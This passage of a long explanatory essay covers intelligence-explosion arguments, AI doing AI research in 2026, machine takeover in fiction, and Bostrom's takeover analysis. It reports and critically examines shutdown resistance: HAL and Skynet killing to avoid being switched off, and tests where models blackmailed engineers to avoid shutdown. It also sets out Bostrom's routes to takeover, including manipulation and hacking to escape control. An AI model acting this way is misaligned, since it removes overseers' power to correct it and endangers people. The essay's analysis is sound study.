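| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | 2 years |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* equals 1, each doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In theory, ability then becomes infinite after 24 months if *r* is 2, and after about 41 months if *r* is 1.5.

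No real machine can reach the infinity that the equation predicts. Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter both accept that physics sets limits. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter adds that today's computers are so far from those limits that growth could transform the world long before reaching them. The steep growth that the equation predicts before the infinity may still be realistic.

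Exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, yet it takes about 70 years to double. A system whose ability doubled every week would also be growing exponentially, but too fast for any parliament to keep up. A fast takeoff therefore requires short doubling times. These can come from a high *r* or from a high *c* alone, so *r* does not strictly have to be above 1.

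The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that nobody knows what units to measure *I* in. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises his point that growth which looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers admits this and restricts his argument to measures that fit the ordinary sense of intelligence. The objection is a good reason to distrust any particular value of *r*. It is weaker against the worry behind the argument, because the date on which an AI first designs a working chip, or first does a year of research in a week, does not depend on the scale.

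### A worked example

Suppose an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, each version is 1.5 times as able as the one before, and the first redesign takes 12 months. If every redesign requires the same amount of work, each one takes two thirds as long as the previous one. The second takes 8 months, the third 5.3 and the fourth 3.6. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many versions follow, because 12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36.

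Now suppose each redesign takes twice as much work as the last, because the AI made the easy improvements first. The second redesign takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months, the third 21.3 and the fourth 28.4. The AI keeps improving, but there is no explosion because each redesign takes longer than the one before.

| Work needed for each redesign | Months for the first four | Time for ten redesigns | r |
|---|---|---|---|
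| Stays the same | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 35 months | 2 |
| Grows 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1 |
| Doubles | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 | 50 years | 0.3 |

Good's premises hold in all three cases, since each version of the AI designs a better one, and after ten redesigns the AI is about 58 times as able. Whether people have three years to respond or fifty depends on how quickly the design work gets harder, which Good does not discuss in his argument.

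Bostrom described this missing quantity in *Superintelligence*. He proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines the case where optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. This is the middle row of the table, where each extra unit of ability takes the same effort, so a 50 per cent gain takes more effort when the AI is already more able. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. For *r* to exceed 1, recalcitrance has to fall as the AI improves, or optimization power has to grow faster than ability.

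Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, and without units the ratio cannot be used to make a forecast. But the ratio helps sort the arguments, because most objections to Good concern either the effort an AI could add or the resistance it would meet.

### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He criticised believers in the explosion for imagining a brain in a jar that can be upgraded on its own. In Chollet's view, a mind works only together with a particular body, environment and upbringing. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. He also pointed out that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not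 take over the world. According to Chollet, it is civilisation, with its books, tools and science, that has been improving itself for thousands of years, and a more intelligent machine would be just another part of it.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg draw a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the more general ability to solve problems using things such as technology. Human intelligence has not changed much, so the growth of human power must come largely from techne.

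Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. One of Chollet's arguments was that general intelligence does not exist because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those possible problems are pure noise, whereas the real world has patterns.

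His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule learns any bias in the coin from experience and loses very little if the coin turns out to be fair. This makes it more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. In a world with patterns, then, some minds are more general than others, and the theorem does not show that people are the most general.

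Yudkowsky's main reply is that Chollet's argument would also rule out things that have happened. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and environment too, and the cleverest chimpanzee has very little power over the world, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans would never walk on the Moon. All humans have roughly the same brain, so we can learn little from the small differences between them about what a very different mind could do. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from, and surpassed everything people knew about Go in three days.

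This is enough to refute the claim that an explosion is impossible, which is all Yudkowsky set out to do, but it is weaker evidence that one is likely. A computer can easily play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won. Most of science has no comparable way to settle whether an idea is right. AI research lies in between. A program can test many small ideas in minutes, but finding out whether a new training method works for a very large model requires training one.

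Chollet also argued from history that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate, even though it builds on its own results, and that physics did about as well in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. He thought that self-improving systems in general run into bottlenecks and end up growing linearly or levelling off. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to find inside a single machine. He rejected the general claim because the world economy also builds on its own output and has grown exponentially.

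Economic history may support a stronger claim, that *r* is above 1 over the very long run. Hutter quotes an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years during the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. But the acceleration came in two jumps thousands of years apart, which gives little evidence of when a third might come, and part of the growth came from population growth.

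### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad notes that the hypothesis has many advocates, including Chalmers, Bostrom and Russell. He objects that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. The best-known figures on this come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied how many researchers it took to keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip. By 2014, a doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

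This is strong evidence that recalcitrance rises, and chips are a fair comparison, since computer hardware is one of the things an AI would have to improve. But recalcitrance may not rise fast enough to prevent an explosion. Chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling took only around 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. Doublings would therefore come faster and faster if each one increased the amount of research that AI could do by more than about 15 per cent. If each one doubled the amount of research, the next would take little more than half as long (1.15 ÷ 2). If each one increased it by only 10 per cent, the next would take longer and growth would slow down.

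Thorstad thinks the return is low, because ability has tended to grow far more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs, for example, needed enormous increases in computing power for fairly steady gains in playing strength. Research may respond differently to more computing power than chess does, and a better algorithm can raise ability without new chips. But anyone who defends Good's argument has to show that the return is high enough, which Good did not try to do.

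### The limits that data set

Benthall approaches recalcitrance from the theory of prediction. Almost any intelligent activity involves prediction, so an AI that cannot quickly get better at predicting cannot undergo an intelligence explosion. He describes an ideal predictor that starts with some beliefs and updates them as data come in, and lists four ways it could improve. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It could calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it could get more informative data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI that only rewrites its own code will soon stop improving, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who holds data.

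Benthall's argument works against an AI that is cut off from the outside world. An AI that people connect to the internet or to laboratory equipment can gather data, and Benthall himself says that the difficulty of doing so depends on the surroundings. He also shows that limits exist without showing how close they are. A weather forecaster cannot do better than a perfect calculation, but forecasts improved for decades because the old calculations were so far from perfect. Yudkowsky calls the inference from limits to safety "bounded, therefore harmless", and compares it to saying that a supernova cannot be dangerous because it is not infinitely hot.

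Benthall's claim about starting beliefs is also too strict for real AI research. Engineers constantly try designs with different built-in assumptions about the world and keep those that learn best. An AI could do the same, although every trial takes computing time.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Chalmers and Hutter both distinguish an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computers design faster computers, which then design the next ones sooner. In the standard example, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. In principle, either could happen without the other.

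Hutter asks what a speed explosion would look like in a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If someone speeds up the whole world uniformly, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks and conversations speed up with them. Outside observers see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow, and they may eventually be unable to tell it from noise. Hutter wonders whether anybody would experience an explosion of intelligence in this case.

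Thinking faster does not necessarily make a mind more intelligent. Walsh argues that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. Vinge made the same point in 1993, when he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought most speculation about superintelligence was limited to minds of this kind.

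But the story starts with an AI that can do AI research, which a dog cannot. A million copies of a competent engineer, or one engineer who thinks a million times faster, might find the better design. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that an AI thinking at a million times human speed could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. A speed explosion could thus lead to an intelligence explosion, as long as research is limited by thinking. An AI that fast would also be hard to supervise, even if it were no wiser than its supervisors, for the reason Wiener gave in 1960.

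### Waiting for computers and experiments

Much of the time in research goes into waiting. Suppose people take 12 months to develop a new AI model, spending 8 months thinking and writing code and 4 months waiting for training runs and test results. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to 4 months, making it three times as fast. Greater intelligence could then speed up the project only by shortening the wait.

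Yudkowsky accepts that such bottlenecks exist but thinks they are small. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not, progress might be 50 times as fast. That implies that only about 2 per cent of the time in AI research goes to work that quicker thinking could not speed up or avoid. Researchers would surely adapt, as he argues, by choosing experiments that need less computing power, but 2 per cent is still very optimistic for a field in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing equipment.

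In the worked example, adding a fixed wait of 4 months to every redesign changes the series from 12, 8 and 5.3 months to 12, 9.3 and 7.6, and the times then shrink towards a floor of 4 months. This bottleneck turns an explosion into exponential growth. Even so, an AI that became 1.5 times as able every four months would be more than 30 times as able after three years. A bottleneck gives people much more time only if it tightens, for example because each new model needs a longer training run or more chips than the last. Chip factories take years to build, and it is hard to see how better software alone could change that quickly.

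Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who must wait for experiments. At each step, a researcher picks an idea to test. A more intelligent researcher is more likely to pick the best available idea rather than a random one, but every test takes the same time. When useful ideas are rare, random picks almost never succeed, and a researcher who picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time is at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10 per cent of the time. Luuk proves that the speedup never exceeds the ratio of the two researchers' intelligence levels.

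The ceiling follows partly from Luuk's assumptions. Intelligence in this model is a probability, so it cannot go above 100 per cent, and a brilliant researcher cannot invent a faster test or think of an idea that nobody has listed. The more useful result is that even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and only 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer. Luuk therefore accepts that purely digital fields are an exception. This exception matters a great deal for Good's argument, because most AI research is digital. An AI could hardly rush the tests of a new drug on patients, but it could run a small test of a change to its own software thousands of times in a morning.

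### AI in AI research in 2026

For decades, people could only argue about Good's machine. In 2026, AI systems began to do a noticeable share of the work of building AI, and companies began to measure that share. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had based its forecast on this kind of feedback, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The numbers are self-reported, Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, and the company benefits if customers think Claude is good at research. Even so, generous ratings alone would not easily explain such a steep rise in six months unless the ratings also became much more generous over that time.

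Alongside the index, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. The two findings are compatible. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double in this way alone, Claude would have to lead at least half of the work. The calculation is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and the work it leads may not take up a matching share of the time. But it shows why an AI's share of research can rise very quickly for a while before the pace of progress changes much. The pace could later change quickly, because each further percentage point speeds up progress more as the share approaches 100.

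Others who looked at the evidence in 2026 did not find an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to produce one. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of a September essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI has been taking over more of the routine work without getting much better at the difficult work, which would keep *r* low. But this is one person's reading of one company's results on a single set of tasks, which may miss progress elsewhere.

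A paper from the same month expresses more alarm. Its more than 20 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark know their companies' unpublished work, which gives their opinion some weight, but an extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. Even if it does, automating a project that takes a person several months would not show whether the next project becomes easier or harder.

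Faster progress alone would not settle whether Good's explosion was happening. AI companies have been buying far more chips every year, which could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to research. Evidence for the explosion would have to show equal steps in ability arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, after allowing for the extra money, chips and staff.

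## Takeovers in fiction, from "R.U.R." to Skynet

Writers imagined machines replacing people long before Good argued that it might happen quickly. Few of their plots include an intelligence explosion, and the most famous plot, that of *The Terminator*, leaves out the steps that are hardest to defend.

### Machines that evolve and workers who revolt

The English author Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, as Taylor and Dorin recount, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a form of life that was evolving far faster than any animal. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2022), he gave the example of the watch, a small and refined descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were creating their own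 successors and should declare "war to the death" on every machine.

In his 1863 letter, Butler expected the machines that succeed humans to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, although Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* describes them as hostile. The machines take over without a fight, because people come to depend on them and spend more and more of their lives looking after them. People also improve the machines, so his scenario does not require machines that design machines. Butler was not firmly committed to this theory, and in 1865 he argued in the same newspaper that machines are extra limbs that people add to their own bodies.

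In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country accept the theory and, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, destroy every machine invented in the previous 300 years. They do so, a treatise in the novel explains, because conscious life has had perhaps twenty million years to develop, while machines have advanced greatly in a thousand and may have millions of years ahead of them. Nobody can say what machines will become, so the treatise concludes that it is safer to stop them early.

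Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, and told the story of a robot revolt. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them all over the world as workers. After a scientist makes some of them more like people, the robots rise up and kill almost everyone, then find that nobody left alive knows how to make more robots. This makes them nearly the opposite of an AI that improves itself. They also resent their masters as enslaved people would, which makes good drama but, like Wiener's example of the clever Greek slave, assumes that a machine has interests of its own.

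### Machines that follow their orders

In other stories, machines take over because they are following their orders. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots that must serve people and guard them from harm stop their owners from doing anything even slightly risky, then use medicine to make them happy about it.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, applies the takeover story to nuclear weapons. The United States puts a computer in charge of its missiles to prevent war, and seals it in a mountain so that no enemy can switch it off. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. In the film, when the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments give in. Colossus then abolishes war, as its makers asked, by ruling the world, and they cannot stop it because they built it so that nobody could.

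HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five crew members after it learns that two of them plan to disconnect it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains that HAL was built to report accurately but had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Even a machine with no fear of death might resist being switched off as HAL does, because a disconnected computer cannot finish its mission. Stuart Russell makes a similar argument, that a capable system will try to keep existing because this helps with almost any task. But HAL is not vastly more intelligent than the crew, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it.

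### Skynet and the five steps

Skynet, the military computer of *The Terminator* (1984), is the fictional AI that people mention most often in debates about takeover. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives the fullest account of its rise. The American military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence on 4 August 1997. It learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian response will kill its enemies at home.

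*Terminator 2* skips the first step of the takeover story, in which an AI becomes as good as people at building AI. A human engineer designs the processor behind Skynet by studying a chip from a robot that Skynet later sends back in time, so the design has no original inventor.

The second and third steps take up one line of dialogue. Growth at a "geometric rate" is exponential, but the film gives no doubling time. Over Skynet's 25 days, an ability that doubled every week would increase about 12-fold, while one that doubled every day would increase more than 33 million-fold. It is also unclear what is growing. Skynet might be learning more about the world, as any trained system does, without becoming better at learning.

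The fourth step, in which the AI's aims differ from human ones, comes when Skynet becomes self-aware and people try to switch it off. By Russell's argument, self-defence is a sensible motive because survival serves some other goal. Skynet's original goal was to defend the United States, but the film drops it. Self-awareness adds little to the explanation, since HAL's reason for resisting would also apply to a system with no inner life.

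Skynet hardly needs intelligence for the fifth step, the takeover itself, because the military has already given it the missiles. The first film describes the defence computers as "trusted to run it all". The same is true in *Colossus*. In both stories, a fairly ordinary computer with the same powers and a serious fault could also have started a nuclear war, so neither does much to explain how an AI without weapons could gain control.

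The films then add hatred of people, human-shaped robots, and a war that the humans eventually win, though they could hardly defeat an AI as superior as the geometric rate suggests. Filmmakers have practical reasons for these choices. In the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), experts point out that films and television need bodies on screen, that conflict holds an audience's attention, and that studios prefer to finance films resembling earlier successes. An AI that prepared quietly for years and then won within hours would also leave the hero little to do. Nick Bostrom calls the resulting distortion a "good story bias".

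*The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won. They keep people alive in pods as a source of energy, and keep their minds in a simulation of ordinary life. The new element is that the victims don't know about the takeover. The energy supply gives the plot a reason to keep people alive, but it makes no physical sense. A human body gives off about 100 watts, all of which comes from its food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

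### Borrowings between fiction and argument

Researchers have borrowed from these stories, though usually less than the anecdotes suggest. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". He was referring to the treatise inside the novel, whose inhabitants destroyed their machines before the machines could rule them. His own reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

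I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, but the film does not include his idea of an intelligence explosion. Clarke's novel refers to Good more directly, crediting him and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with showing, in a fictional 1980s, how to grow neural networks automatically.

Vernor Vinge wrote about the singularity in both fiction and essays. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), about travellers who find that humanity has disappeared from Earth, came seven years before his NASA talk on the subject. In the talk, he said that science fiction writers had been among the first to run into the problem, because they could not plausibly write about a future shaped by minds greater than their own. A novelist's difficulty in imagining something is weak evidence that it will happen, but it helps explain why Vinge described the singularity as a limit to prediction, whereas Good had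 described it as a feat of engineering.

Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the film *Transcendence* (2014), in which a dying researcher's mind becomes a superintelligent computer program, to introduce a newspaper article on the risks of AI. *The Independent* published it on 1 May 2014 under a headline that named the film and asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The film helped attract readers, but none of the article's argument came from it. One of Hawking's co-authors was Russell, whose main concern is that AI may be given badly specified objectives.

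### Two film nights at Camp David

Two American presidents reportedly watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David and took it seriously enough for it to affect policy. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* there on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what he thinks is a game. Four days later, Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to Kaplan (2016). Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

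Kaplan's account is fairly good evidence that a film influenced policy, because it identifies the people, the question and the document that followed. But The War Zone and an oral history in MEL Magazine both draw on Kaplan, so they do not confirm his account independently. Vessey's answer suggests that somebody in the government already understood the danger, in which case the film only drew the president's attention to it. Reagan was also worried about people breaking into computers rather than computers taking over.

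The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. He had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order, but Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that "if he hadn't already been concerned" before the film, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

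Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, include that remark in an account of months of preparation. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned technology executives himself. He had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard about software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The fakes led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. None of the provisions described in the article depends on the film.

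### Stories and public opinion

The claim that films have taught the public to fear AI is plausible but hard to demonstrate. The Royal Society's report came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It calls the Terminator the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety, and contrasts it with Japan's Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. It warns that false fears can distort debate and lead to bad regulation, but also records some participants' view that fear of nuclear power had partly helped, by leading its developers to build safety into their work. All of this is informed opinion, since the workshops did not measure how stories affect audiences.

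For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain before ChatGPT arrived, and weighted the answers to represent the population. They presented eight claims about what AI might do, and the table gives the results for five.

| AI might … | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| make people too reliant on machines and replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
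| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The researchers call the fourth claim "Uprising", but respondents read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Some of the 30 per cent may have agreed with that without expecting computers to rebel as Skynet does.

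The survey cannot show where these ideas came from, because it did not ask which films people had seen. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers consider these numbers too small to support any conclusion. Because tabloids so often illustrate AI news with the Terminator, the researchers were surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard the "Uprising" claim (39 per cent against 47). Even a strong link between watching such films and fearing AI would not show that the films cause the fear, since people who already worry about machines may choose to watch them.

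Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning what people see. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the catastrophic narratives increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed capacity for worry. But governments and research funders have fixed budgets and limited time, and the experiments did not test how they behave. The experiments also tested the effects of headlines, not films.

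*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured the effect of more extensive persuasion. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a discussion of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while a fifth of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The results suggest that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, although the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the book was not fiction.

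### Stories in the training data

By 2026 AI developers had a more practical reason to care about these plots, since language models learn from them. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4 reads a fictional company's email and finds that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's later attempts to correct such behaviour. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), they think the model "most likely learned" it from science fiction, and had some success training it further on stories about a well-behaved AI.

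If the researchers are right, fiction about the fourth step of the takeover story has made that step a little more likely, since a model trained on many stories about a threatened computer has learned how such stories usually continue. But the evidence that fiction is the cause is thin. On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals withdrew its earlier statement that science fiction was the proven cause and called it the researchers' preferred hypothesis. The new stories improved the model's behavior, but that doesn't prove that the old ones caused the problem. The new stories might have helped simply by giving the model examples of good conduct in situations that its earlier safety training had not covered. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the stories about evil AI, and compare how they behave.

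### What critics do with Skynet

Russell's argument does not depend on the time travel and robot armies that the *Terminator* films added, so critics who mention Skynet to suggest that fear of a takeover is childish do not refute it. They are right that the films are unrealistic. Yoshua Bengio, who has since signed warnings about advanced AI, once complained that the films do not fit how researchers build AI systems. The films can also mislead people who already fear a takeover. Their vivid details make a takeover easier to picture and therefore easier to believe in, although each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

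Other critics object that Skynet draws attention away from military AI that already exists. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues this in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* (2026). He thinks the debate about superintelligence deserves attention but depends on a "chain of large and unproven steps", none of which is needed for weapons that find and attack targets. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in August 2026 that the country's troops were attacking targets with the help of over 70 AI and computer vision systems. Some drones can lock on to a target and finish the attack even if jamming cuts their link to the operator.

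Thorne's main example comes from a CNN investigation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

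People were involved at every stage of that case, and they passed the error along until the last moment. Thorne connects this with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and recalls that in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after operators accepted the system's mistaken identification. He recommends labelling AI output clearly and checking it against independent sources before anyone acts on it. That would have helped with the ship, but it would do less for a drone that has lost its link, because nobody can check the target after that point.

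Thorne makes a convincing case that military AI is dangerous now. He gives less evidence that Skynet distracts people from that danger, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that it doesn't, at least for individuals. He uses the film himself to interest readers in targeting software and intelligence reports. An NDTV article similarly uses Skynet to introduce the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, but the film also leads it to discuss whether AI is becoming sentient, which has little bearing on whether a military should trust a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo.

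## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and the step from intelligence to control

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, covers the last two steps of the takeover story, in which the AI's aims differ from human ones and it takes control. Skynet and Colossus start out in charge of nuclear missiles, but Bostrom considers the harder case of an AI that starts with only its intelligence.

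Bostrom's "Superintelligence" opens with a fable. Some sparrows, worn out from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them and guard them against the cat. They decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, suggests learning how to tame an owl first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and most of them fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind discover that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

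The fable makes Bostrom's case look easier to make than it is, because everyone knows that owls eat small birds and can overpower them. A machine has no natural appetite, so Bostrom has to explain why its aims would be dangerous and how it would gain the power to act on them.

### Any aim, and what most aims require

Bostrom bases his account of aims on two claims, which Brundage (2015) sets out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence only measures how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis includes Russell's point that survival and resources help with almost any task. Bostrom adds that an agent is also more likely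 to achieve almost any goal if it keeps that goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and improves its technology.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that runs a factory and has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More steel and electricity mean more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It never has enough, because one more paperclip always counts as an improvement. If it became powerful enough, it would turn the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and the means of making them.

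Bostrom argues that asking for only a million paperclips would not fix the problem, because a machine that reasons with probabilities can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Suppose it estimates the chance of a miscount at one in a million, and another count would cut that to one in a billion. If it has no other goal, it would use any amount of resources to recount, and to build a bigger computer to check the recount. A machine that stopped once it was 99 per cent sure would avoid this problem, but it might still choose a drastic plan for reaching 99 per cent.

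The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it cannot show that dangerous aims are likely. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski criticized the paperclip example on this point in his Zagreb talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He thinks complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a real paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. Today's language models fit his guess better than the paperclip example, because training on human writing gives them a jumble of humanlike habits. But an AI with many goals would still find money and computing power useful for most of them. Almost everyone could use more money too, yet very few people rob banks, so it matters more whether any of the AI's goals counts against taking these resources.

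### Six ways to turn thought into power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2016) expects intelligence to bring power because it did so for humans. He attributes human dominance to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and he argues that human fate could come to depend on machines in the same way.

He then lists six "superpowers" that an AI could use to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives the purpose of each.

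| Superpower | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | improving itself |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support and getting people to release it |
| Hacking | stealing computers and money, and escaping control |
| Technology research | making weapons and surveillance tools |
| Economic productivity | earning money to pay for the rest |

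An AI need not start with all six superpowers, because one that is good enough at AI research can build the others for itself. But Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if the AI is far better at it than the rest of civilisation put together. A program that was better than every individual hacker would still not qualify if all the world's security staff, with their own software, could stop it.

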